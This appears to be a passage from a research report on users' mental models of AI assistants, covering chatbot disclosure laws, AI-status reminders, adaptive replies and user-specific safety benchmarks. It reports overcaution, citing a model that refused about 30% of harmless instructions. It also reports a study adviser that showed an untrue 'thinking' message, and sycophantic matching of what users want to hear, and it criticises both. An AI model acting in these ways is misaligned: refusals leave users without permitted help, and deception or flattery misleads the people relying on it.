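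The evidence is weak in several places. The pilot, with eight people, had the opposite result: 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who knew how the assistant worked were faulty, compared with 22% for the others. On that result alone, a developer would have chosen the longer video. In the full study, 67% of the group with the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. When the researchers took native language into account, the *p*-value for faulty suggestions accepted rose from 0.015 to 0.07. The difference in ease of use also missed the stricter threshold of 0.01, which they had set because they were testing five ratings at once.

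The study gives developers good reason not to assume that a user who understands the assistant will check it, though it doesn't prove that explanations make people careless. Rismani and colleagues recommend that designers put less effort into describing how a system works and more into features that show the quality of a suggestion or prompt the user to reflect. Knowing how a suggestion came about doesn't tell a user whether it contains a mistake, just as knowing about sycophancy only partly protects her from it.

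### Laws about what a user would believe

Lawmakers have mostly tried to correct one belief, that the chatbot is a person. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to give "a clear and conspicuous notification" that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be "misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026).

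SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly as systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users might meet the definition even if its maker never intended it as a companion.

The test depends on an imaginary reasonable person, so a company doesn't have to find out what its actual users believe. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply the test. An earlier version of the bill avoided this problem because, according to a California State Assembly analysis, it required a notice to every user at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that. The final law requires the three-hourly reminder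 only for users the company knows are minors.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires disclosure by default. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would already be clear to someone "reasonably well-informed", as Covington quotes it. TrustArc notes that this person must also be observant and circumspect, but that companies must give special consideration to children and to people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the notice must come no later than the first interaction.

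| Law | In force from | Who gets the notice | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Users of AI companions | Regularly |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Users whom the chatbot could mislead, and all known minors | At least every three hours for known minors |
| EU, Article 50(1) of the AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Everyone, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction |
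| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Users of companion chatbots | Repeatedly, and hourly for minors |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Users of companion chatbots | Not compared here |

Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the New York law. Oregon and Washington both passed their laws in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington requires "clear and ongoing disclosure" (Buckley, *Washington State Enacts First of Its Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law*). MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that Washington requires hourly reminders and that Oregon requires companies to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. This Oregon rule restricts what the chatbot does, so it doesn't depend on a teenager believing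 a notice.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* list helping people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI" as one aim of disclosure. A notice can help the 6% of people in the Searchlight survey who said that someone in the background writes each answer, but it doesn't help the 45% who thought the answers come from a database. The three users who asked about leaving their jobs could all read "You are talking to an AI", agree with it and make the same decisions.

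### Whether "I am an AI" reminders help

Reminding people that they are using an AI, when they already know it, is meant to make them less likely to become attached. In an opinion paper of February 2026, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute that it works. They cite several studies in which people were strongly attached to chatbots they knew were not human. They also argue that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them. If confiding makes people feel closer to the chatbot, a reminder could strengthen their attachment.

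Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could hurt people. Someone who feels that only her chatbot supports her may feel more alone when it reminds her that it isn't a person. In the most extreme case, they warn, reminding a user that the companion can't be reached in this world could encourage suicide. They mention a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot. One death can't show that a reminder contributed, and they present no experiment that compares users with and without reminders. But the possible harm is serious enough that a developer shouldn't assume reminders are harmless.

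In *CompanionSim* (2026), American participants rated chatbot replies. When a reply included a disclaimer or a statement that the chatbot was an AI, they liked the chatbot less and had less cognitive trust in it, meaning trust in its competence. The study reports no such drop in affective trust, the emotional kind. If the same is true in real use, an "I am an AI" reminder would mainly reduce the wrong kind of trust for a user who sees the assistant as a confidant. She would still feel that it cares about her but take its information less seriously, including a crisis line number.

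*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), by contrast, recommends that chatbots which encourage people to open up should make clear that they are not people, have no feelings and can't replace human care. It found that people who disclosed more to companion chatbots had lower wellbeing. This finding is a reason for concern, but unhappy people may simply have more to disclose. It also doesn't show that a reminder would help.

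A developer who aimed reminders at lonely users would miss many of the people who see the chatbot as most humanlike. In the 21-day trial reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), people who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more humanlike, but lonelier people did not. Lonely people may also have more to lose from reminders. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between using AI companions and higher wellbeing was strongest among the loneliest. It also cites studies that link heavy use to greater loneliness and dependence.

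None of these studies randomly assigned lonely users to receive reminders or not. On the present evidence, a notice at the start is easy to provide and corrects a mistaken belief that a few people hold. Repeating it probably does little to reduce attachment and may hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. Where the law requires repetition, developers can still choose the wording carefully.

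### How to correct a belief

The procedure below follows from these findings, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

A user's false belief about the assistant needs correcting when it is about to lead the user to skip a check, take a risk or reveal something. A man who calls the assistant "mate" while converting a recipe to metric units needs no correction, but he does need it if he tells the assistant about a crime because he thinks a mate wouldn't repeat it. The same test rules out lectures on how language models work, since they are rarely relevant to the user's decision.

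The assistant should correct a belief just before it matters, so a privacy notice at sign-up comes too early. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest pausing reminders at some moments to protect users' mental health, and think the reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations. In a crisis, the assistant should therefore correct only beliefs that could stop the user from getting help.

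Researchers have not yet established the best words. MSUToday (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want studies of how to phrase reminders. Until those exist, it seems sensible to state one fact about this particular reply and follow it with something the user can do. These are some examples:

| What the user believes | When to correct it | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| It has checked my whole budget | She says she will resign tomorrow | "I only added up the figures you typed. Is anything missing, such as health insurance?" |
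| It found this advice somewhere | He is about to rely on "six months of savings" | "I didn't search for that figure, so I can't show you a source. Shall I look for one?" |
| It would get help if I were in danger | She says she feels unsafe tonight | "I can't contact anyone for you. Who could you ring now?" |
| This stays between us | She starts to describe a friend's illness | "The company that runs me may store this chat. You can leave out her name." |

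Each sentence of a correction must be true of the product. An assistant that can send messages on the user's behalf shouldn't say it can't contact anyone. Tone matters too, because participants in *CompanionSim* had less of both kinds of trust in chatbots whose replies invalidated the user. A correction such as "I'm just a program, so don't get attached" makes the user feel foolish for holding the belief.

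A failed correction is easy to miss, because the user may agree with it. If she writes "I know you're only an AI, but you're the only one I can ask" and then resigns without looking at her budget again, she has accepted the correction without acting on it. Developers should therefore look at what users do next, such as whether they supply the missing figure, open a source or call someone. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a tool that adds warnings to people's chatbot conversations, compares a week without warnings to a week with them. In its survey, users report whether they noticed themselves checking other sources or becoming more sceptical of confident or flattering replies, or whether they carried on as usual. Records of what users did would be stronger evidence than these self-reports.

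A correction can also make things worse. Users may become more confident and accept more mistakes, as may have happened in the cover-letter study. They may also start rejecting good answers along with bad ones, which a developer would notice only if the test included some correct answers. Someone who had been confiding in the assistant may stop after a reminder. She may have called her sister instead, or she may now have nobody to talk to, so a drop in use doesn't prove that the correction worked.

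When a correction fails, the developer can try a more specific one or show it closer to the moment when the user makes a decision. If that fails too, repeating the correction more often is unlikely to help, and it is better to change the reply so that it does less harm to users who still hold the mistaken belief.

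## Whether the assistant should adapt to the mental model it detects

A developer who knows that users misunderstand an assistant can respond in three ways. The first is to give everyone the same reply, written to be safe for the user whom a misunderstanding would hurt most. The second is to correct the misunderstanding. The third, adaptation, is to have the assistant guess what each user thinks it is and change its reply accordingly.

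The policies differ in how they handle the man who asked how many months of savings he needed before leaving his job. Under the first, the assistant gives dated sources with the supporting passages to everyone who asks, including an economist who only wanted a number. Under the second, it tells him that it didn't search for the figure. Under the third, it shows sources only to people who seem to mistake its answers for search results.

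An assistant that adapts can change its presentation, such as the order of a reply, its warmth or the sources it displays. It can also change the substance, meaning what it claims, recommends, leaves out or refuses. Stated confidence is part of the substance, though it can look like presentation. If an assistant tells one user "I'm sure" and another "I'm not sure" about the same claim, at least one of those statements is false. A rough check is to imagine the two users comparing their replies. If one of them learned something important that the other didn't, the substance changed.

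How the assistant adapts also matters. It can match the user's belief, such as by talking like a friend to someone who thinks it is one, or it can counter the risk the belief creates, such as by encouraging that person to ring their sister. Some objections to adaptation apply mainly to matching, while the most direct experiment on adaptation tested countering.

### An adviser that responds to trust

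*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested an AI adviser that gave people different extra information depending on how much they trusted it. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task, based on everything so far. That rating determined what the AI added to its next answer.

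Some participants were graduates answering school science questions with two options, and they got 67% right without help. Others were doctors choosing between four diagnoses for invented patients, and they got 74% right. In most experiments the researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its accuracy. One version was right 71% of the time and stated its confidence accurately. The other, which only the science group used, was right 64% of the time and overconfident. Each condition had 30 people for the science questions or 20 doctors.

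The researchers first checked that trust affected reliance. They looked only at problems where the participant and the AI initially disagreed, because people nearly always keep their answer when the AI gives the same one. Doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

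The table shows what the AI then did at each extreme of trust and how the results compared with those of an AI that added nothing.

| Last trust rating | What changed | Result at that level of trust |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | The AI gave three or four sentences supporting its answer | Under-reliance fell by 13–31%, accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| 4 or lower | "The AI is thinking..." appeared for ten seconds before the answer | No clear benefit |
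| 9 or 10 | The AI gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong | Over-reliance fell by 10–23%, accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| 9 or 10 | The participant had to wait ten seconds before deciding | Less over-reliance, better accuracy |

The "thinking" message was untrue, because the AI did no extra thinking. An honest developer couldn't have used it even if it had worked.

Adding the same explanations to every answer was less useful. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who never saw any. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if they always saw counter-explanations than if they saw none. The researchers suspect that people who always see explanations come across many misleading ones and stop trusting them, or stop reading them closely. This is the best evidence so far that adapting to users can work better than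 behaving the same way with everyone.

In the last experiment, two groups of 30 people answered the science questions with a real language model, one of Meta's small Llama models. For one group, the model used both kinds of explanation, depending on the person's trust. These figures again cover only problems on which the person and the model initially disagreed.

| | No adaptation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
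| Right answers rejected when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The biggest obstacle to using this in a product is that real users don't rate their trust after every reply. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from events in the session, such as how often the AI had been right in the last five problems. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught. None of the five scored above 0.5 for either high or low trust. A detector would score 0.5 if it caught half the cases and half its flags were right. A real assistant could also use the user's own words, which might help.

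Participants also learned the right answer within seconds. Someone who asks an assistant about a medicine may not find out for months whether the advice was good, so she has much less feedback to help her correct how much she trusts the assistant.

I would add two doubts about the comparison itself.

The explanations could themselves change people's trust, so the people who reached a rating of 9 or 10 in one group may have differed from those in the other, and groups of 20 or 30 are too small for such differences to even out reliably. Srinivasan and Thomason also acknowledge that high trust may do little harm when the AI is much more accurate than the user. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, giving its most trusting users reasons to doubt every answer could lead them to reject many correct ones.

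The study also adapted the AI's behaviour to users' trust rather than to their mental models. A trust rating of 9 could come from someone who thinks the AI computes its answers or from someone who thinks it cares about her. A list of reasons why a diagnosis might be wrong could help the first user but do little for the second.

### Reasons to adapt

People fit their words to the listener. A pharmacist explains a dose differently to a nurse than to a worried father. The father can tell how she is speaking to him and correct her if she has misjudged him, but an assistant's user usually can't see what the assistant has guessed. That is a reason to make the guess visible, and only a weak reason to stop guessing. The work on Verbalized Assumptions showed that language models already vary their replies with what they infer about the user, so some unplanned adaptation happens even when a developer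 makes no decision about it.

Product safety offers another argument for adaptation, though it supports a uniform safe reply at least as well. Manufacturers commonly have to plan for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database is so common that a developer can hardly call it unforeseeable. But a safeguard doesn't have to adapt to each user. The guard on a circular saw protects carpenters and beginners alike, without anyone having to work out which of them is using it. A developer needs adaptation only where a uniform safe reply would make the assistant less useful.

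A well-informed user can lose time on caveats she doesn't need, and a refusal leaves her without an answer. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to refusals. They gave 480 participants a question to put to a chatbot, such as a request for classic jokes, and a harmless or harmful motive for asking it. Participants then judged one of five kinds of reply, ranging from "I can't answer that" to a full answer. Their judgements depended heavily on the kind of reply and hardly at all on the motive. A partial answer, which gave general information but nothing specific enough to act on, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

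Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent. If that carries over to mental models, careful wording could remove much of the downside of caution without any detector. However, the partial answers in the study were deliberately vague, with no mention that anything was missing. A user who thinks of the assistant as a search engine would assume she had seen everything available. Telling her that something has been withheld is safer, even though participants liked such replies less.

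### Reasons not to

The detector will often be wrong. Most of the flags in the invented example of 1,000 conversations were mistaken, and the trust estimators did not do well either. How much a mistaken flag matters depends on what the assistant does in response. A misjudged user loses a few seconds if the assistant adds "Have you talked to your sister about this?", but if it withholds an answer, she may lose something she needed without ever knowing why.

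Privacy is a harder problem. "This woman has nobody else to talk to" is a sensitive fact, and a company that records it could use it to sell her a subscription. An assistant could remove some of the danger by making the inference within a single conversation and then discarding it. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust, and oppose using such models to manipulate people. Disclosure would let users object, although some may dislike learning that software has classed them as too trusting.

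Adaptation can also give some people a worse service. If the detector classified an emotional style of writing as confiding, people who write that way would get comfort where others get figures, whatever they had wanted. Giving everybody identical words isn't obviously fairer, since the three people who asked about leaving their jobs got the same reply and only one was ready to resign because of it. The developer can instead give every user the same facts and vary only the order and tone, so that a misjudged user loses much less.

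The same distinction helps to judge when an assistant is being paternalistic. If an assistant decides a user is too attached to it and so doesn't tell her how people come off a medicine, it has made a choice for her, because she can't use information she never received. If it points out a risk she hasn't mentioned, she still makes the choice herself, with more information. Constant unrequested warnings can also be patronising, but she can ignore them.

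There are two further objections to matching. An assistant that talks like a friend to someone who believes it is her friend gives her more evidence for that belief. And an assistant that agrees because it infers that the user wants agreement is being sycophantic, even if the developer calls this personalisation. Countering avoids both problems, but it can be one-sided. In *Adjust for Trust*, only people who doubted the AI received supporting explanations, and they received them even when the AI was wrong. The technique reduced mistakes overall, but a company could also use it simply to make people rely on its product more.

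Finally, users may learn to present themselves in whatever way gets the response they want. If an assistant drops its warnings for people who sound like clinicians, other people will learn to sound like clinicians. A lonely user might learn, without intending to deceive anyone, that sounding desperate gets her warmer replies. Users have less reason to pretend when the assistant gives everyone the same substance. The lonely user's reward is the warmth itself, but an assistant that is reasonably warm to begin with would give her less reason to exaggerate.

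### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The version of 29 October 2026 rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This gives models a reason to infer things about users, and other parts of the document limit how they may use what they infer.

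The clearest limit falls near the line between presentation and substance. OpenAI wants the model to adapt its style to what people prefer. Users can also ask for a particular point of view, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should not infer that request from "what it thinks they want to hear". Honesty includes being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", which would rule out sounding surer of the same claim with one user than with another. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

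A new section covers what models may do with memories and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes several of its rules, and most of them apply easily to a detected mental model:

- A request made in one situation doesn't become a lasting preference. A woman who confided in the assistant at midnight may want only a recipe converted at noon.
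- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and inferred preferences never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. If she asks for just the numbers, she should get just the numbers.
- When something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask.
- Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and the model should answer truthfully if they ask how it used what it knows about them.

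OpenAI also warns against paternalism, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which says that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may suggest that a user will regret sending an angry email, but it should not act as if she has already made the decision it predicts. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example arguably has an obvious answer too, since waiting until morning usually does no harm.

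*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, judges a person's reliance on Claude by whether they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants working code may be happy never to learn how to write it, while someone who relies on Claude for emotional support should get that support and help finding other sources of it. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is. Claude should also be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". However warm it is, it must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", a line Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

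Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic also suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. That response may not be the safest one for the reader most at risk, because a small risk to a few people can be worth accepting if the answer helps many others. When the possible harm is extreme, though, even a very rare kind of sender can be enough to change the response.

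Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so the documents are evidence only of what the companies intend.

### Age prediction

ChatGPT already changes its behaviour based on an estimate of whether a user is under 18. OpenAI began rolling out the model that makes this estimate in January 2026. It uses signals such as how old the account is, what times of day the person is active, how they use ChatGPT and what age they gave. For accounts that seem to belong to minors, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual or violent role play. It applies the same restrictions by default when OpenAI isn't confident of someone's age. Adults misclassified as minors can restore full access by verifying their age, for instance with a selfie.

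The case for adapting to a user's age is stronger than the case for adapting to their beliefs about the assistant, because age has a definite true value. The company can measure how often its predictions are wrong, and a user can prove them wrong, whereas no document shows that someone thinks of ChatGPT as a search engine. But because the system changes the substance of answers, a teenager has an obvious reason to pose as an adult. Proving one's age also means giving up some privacy, since an adult who never wanted to identify himself has to send someone a picture of his face. A developer who wanted to restrict what users can read when they seem to treat the assistant as a confidant would face all of these problems, with no birth date to settle disputed cases.

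### Stopping a medicine

Suppose a woman has written to an assistant almost every night for six weeks. She has been taking sertraline, an antidepressant, for eight months. Tonight she writes that talking to the assistant has helped more than the tablets did and that she is ready to stop taking them. She adds, "You'd tell me if that was a bad idea, wouldn't you?"

A uniform reply, safe for the most exposed reader, might be:

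> Don't stop sertraline suddenly. That can cause dizziness, anxiety and trouble sleeping, and your depression could come back. Feeling better may mean it is working. If you want to stop, talk to your doctor or a pharmacist first. Doctors usually lower the dose in steps. If you have a swollen face or trouble breathing, get emergency help now.

This reply contains the facts she needs, and someone who has already agreed a plan with her doctor loses only a few seconds reading it. The last sentence is there because readers face different dangers. For most people the danger is stopping too fast, but a blanket rule to keep taking a medicine until a doctor says otherwise could hurt someone having a severe allergic reaction. The reply's weakness is that it reads like a leaflet and doesn't answer the question she asked, as a friend would.

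A correction answers it:

> I can't promise that I would. I only know what you write to me. I haven't seen your medical records, and I won't notice if you feel worse next week.

This addresses her most dangerous belief, that the assistant's silence would mean she was safe. But on its own it gives her no information about withdrawal, so she could accept all of it and still stop taking the tablets tonight.

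An assistant that matched its substance to what a confidant seems to want might write:

> You know yourself better than anyone, and you've come so far. If you feel ready, trust that.

That could make her ill. The opposite mistake would be to class her as vulnerable and refuse to discuss medication at all, so she wouldn't learn from the assistant that people usually come off sertraline gradually.

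The safest version keeps the facts of the uniform reply, adds the correction and adapts only the presentation:

> It's good that these weeks have been easier. I'd advise against stopping the sertraline suddenly, though, because that can cause dizziness, anxiety and trouble sleeping, and the depression could come back. The tablets may be part of why you feel better. Coming off them may still be right for you, but doctors usually lower the dose in steps, so I'd talk to yours or a pharmacist first. I can't promise to tell you if it's a bad idea, because I only know what you write here and won't notice if you feel worse next week. Have you missed any doses or had side effects? A swollen face or trouble breathing needs emergency help. Otherwise, I can help you write to your doctor now.

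If the detector flags her by mistake and she only wanted information, she still gets all of it, in a slightly longer reply. If it fails to flag her when it should, she gets the uniform reply, which still tells her not to stop suddenly. Both replies include the warning, so neither error removes it. Nobody has tested these replies against one another, and a clinician should check the wording before a developer uses anything like them.

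### Choosing a policy

The choice depends on how severe the harm could be, whether the user could undo it, how reliable the detection is and what each kind of error would cost. Let *q* be the chance that a user holds the risky belief. Let *B* be the harm that a changed reply would prevent if she does, and *C* the harm it would do if she doesn't. The change is worth making, on average, when

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*C*, which means *B* / *C* > (1 − *q*) / *q*

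In the example of 1,000 conversations, the detector flagged 40 correctly and 95 wrongly. Adapting to a flagged user is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit when the flag is right is at least 95 / 40, or about 2.4, times the harm when it is wrong. Of the 865 conversations it didn't flag, 10 were confidant use and 855 were not, so adapting to those users is worthwhile only if the benefit is at least about 86 times the harm.

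| Benefit divided by cost | Who should get the changed reply | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.4 | Nobody | Refusing to discuss a medicine |
| 2.4 to 86 | Flagged users | Asking who else she has talked to |
| Above 86 | Everyone | Warning against stopping sertraline suddenly |

The detector is useful only in the middle row. In the top row it isn't reliable enough to justify the change, and in the bottom row the change is worth making without it. A better detector would widen the range of cases that the middle row covers. The examples are guesses about where each change belongs. A developer will rarely know *B* or *C* precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough to tell which row applies.

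In practice, a developer could work through these steps:

1. Imagine that the user acts on the ordinary reply while holding the riskiest plausible belief about the assistant. Estimate how bad the result would be and whether she would notice in time to undo it.
2. If the harm is severe or irreversible, put whatever prevents it into everyone's reply, provided that it costs other readers little. This should cover most of the serious cases.
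3. If a specific false belief could still cause the harm, correct that belief in the same reply.
4. For whatever remains, compare the benefit with the cost at the detector's actual error rate, and adapt only the presentation. Where the adaptation would counter the user's belief, check that it doesn't drive her away from a correct answer.
5. If the right answer depends on something the assistant can't infer reliably, have it ask. "Are you thinking of stopping tonight, or planning for later?" is quicker than a detector and more likely to be right.
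6. Change the substance only on the basis of something the user has said or the developer can verify, and give her a way to challenge a mistake.

The sixth step is hardest to follow when people have a reason to lie and the harm is serious, as with age. OpenAI's choice to treat users as minors when their age is uncertain makes sense if an adult can correct the mistake in a few minutes and a child mistaken for an adult might not recover from the harm. It would make less sense if proving one's age took a week, or if the version for minors withheld information that an adult needed urgently.

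## Testing whether a behaviour is safe across mental models

After a developer chooses a reply, someone has to check that it is safe for users with different mental models of the assistant. The usual safety tests don't do this. Most of them score single replies to prompts that researchers wrote, according to reviews cited in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024). The few that involve people or longer conversations tend to assume a malicious user. These tests are worth running, because instructions for making a bomb are dangerous whoever reads them. But *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) argues that they are not enough, because harm also depends on who uses a system, for what purpose and in what circumstances.

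### The same advice for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety score changes when the judge knows who is asking. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and personal finance and used language models to turn them into general questions, such as how to tell whether a house is too expensive. They put 48 of these questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

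People with professional experience in health care or financial advice then wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile had 14 entries, including income, debt, health and family situation. OpenAI's o3 scored every reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for a user with one of the profiles. The models that wrote the replies were not given the profiles.

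| Advice | Model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Health | GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

For highly vulnerable users, safety scores for identical replies fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). One profile was of a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia. In reply to her question about losing weight, the assistant told her to eat a bit less and weigh herself once or twice a week, and mentioned disordered eating only in the last line.

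Another example is less convincing. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asked what to do with a small inheritance, and the assistant suggested putting it in a savings account while he decided. Kempermann and colleagues count this as harmful because his card charges over 20% interest and savings earn about 4%. But the assistant's next step was to pay off expensive debt, and a month's delay would cost him about $47.

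The size of the drop is also uncertain. The instructions let the judge subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources, so up to half of the two-point drop may have come from the instructions. No experts checked o3's scores. General advice still plausibly suits vulnerable people less well, and the pattern was the same for all three models.

Real users often say something about themselves, which might help the model give safer advice. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose the facts by asking regular users of language models what they would mention and, separately, by asking professionals what mattered most. The two lists were similar, and using one rather than the other made no significant difference. Five facts reduced the gap for highly vulnerable users from 1.7–2.2 points to 0.7–1.4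 points. Because a gap remained, a developer can't rely on users to volunteer everything that would make an answer safe for them.

### Refusal as a measure of safety

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced U-SafeBench, which tests how models respond when given the user's profile. It defines a reply as unsafe for a specific user if it is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group. For example, explaining how long a person can survive without food is safe for most people but may be risky for someone with an eating disorder.

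The benchmark has 157 user profiles of medical conditions and criminal records. It pairs them with 1,507 instructions that would be harmful for the user described. It also includes 429 harmless pairs, in which the user is, for instance, a healthy adult with no criminal record. A model's safety score is the share of harmful instructions it refuses.

The 18 models averaged 18.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of the harmless instructions. When asked to list what this user should avoid before answering, it refused 83.5% of the harmful instructions and slightly fewer of the harmless ones than before. Most other models improved much less.

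Refusal is a poor measure of safety for the cases in this report. A model that refused to discuss sertraline with the woman who wanted to stop taking it would pass, while one that explained why stopping suddenly is risky and how doctors lower the dose could fail because it answered her. The researchers also limited replies to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, so a later warning would not have counted. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four more recent models on safety questions in Chinese and found that between 11% and 28% of their answers were unsafe. Refusal rates alone did not explain which models were safer.

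### Newer models

All the models in U-SafeBench date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on current ones. Two similar tests from 2026 give some idea of how newer models behave.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5, on photographs and questions from users whose profiles the models couldn't see. In one example, a user who may have a nut allergy asks about a piece of baklava. The models answered directly 86% to 99% of the time instead of asking for more information. Without the profiles, none scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any of the 12 subject areas, and all improved when they could see them. Part of the low score was unavoidable, because one of the five scoring criteria was how well the advice fitted the user.

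*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children. The share of unacceptable replies ranged from 2% to 58% across models. The benchmark accepts replies that calm a situation or direct the child to help, as well as refusals, which makes it a better guide than counting refusals alone. Some of its prompts come from imaginary children who treat the AI as a friend or therapist, so it comes closer than the other tests to testing beliefs about the assistant. But it doesn't compare those children with others who ask the same thing and see the AI differently.

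*Safe for Whom?* and U-SafeBench vary users' circumstances but not their beliefs about the assistant. The 17-year-old's profile doesn't specify whether she thinks the assistant worked out her ideal weight, found it on a medical website or wants her to get well. Even if the profile included her belief, the judge would still have to guess what someone with that belief would conclude from the reply. The test would then measure the judge's C(M(*t*)), in Norman's notation, but what matters is what people with that mental model do.

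### A test that varies beliefs

The closest study is the second video experiment by Chen and colleagues, but it had no search-engine group and no follow-up. A fuller test could work as follows.

The researchers randomly assign people to one of four introductions to the assistant. One says that it calculates its answers, one that it looks them up, and one that it is a companion. The fourth doesn't say how it works. The introductions are equally long, and none mentions how often the assistant is right, since that would change people's trust directly. Some of the introductions will be misleading, so the researchers need to get participants' consent to this in advance and tell them the truth afterwards. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did both when their experiments required deception in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

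Everyone then reads replies from the same fixed set. Each reply has an ordinary version and one rewritten to be safer, and each person sees one of the two at random. For each mental model, the set should include a reply that could mislead people who hold it, and all four groups should see every kind of reply.

| Reply | Who it is most likely to mislead | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| A budget total that leaves out health insurance | People who think it calculates | Whether they add the missing cost |
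| A claim with a link that doesn't support it | People who think it looks things up | Whether they open the link, and what they answer |
| Approval of a plan to resign | People who see it as a friend | Whether they still talk to the person they had meant to ask |

Showing every kind of reply to every group matters because averages can hide an effect. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, asked language models to play users deciding whether to rely on an AI agent. They paired each of 90 questions with five descriptions of the agent's speciality, such as mathematics or law. Averaged over all the questions, one model relied on the "mathematics" and "law" agents almost equally, but it was 13 points more likely to rely on an agent whose speciality matched the question. Similarly, introducing the assistant as a companion might make people rely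 more on its personal advice and less on its sums, leaving the average unchanged.

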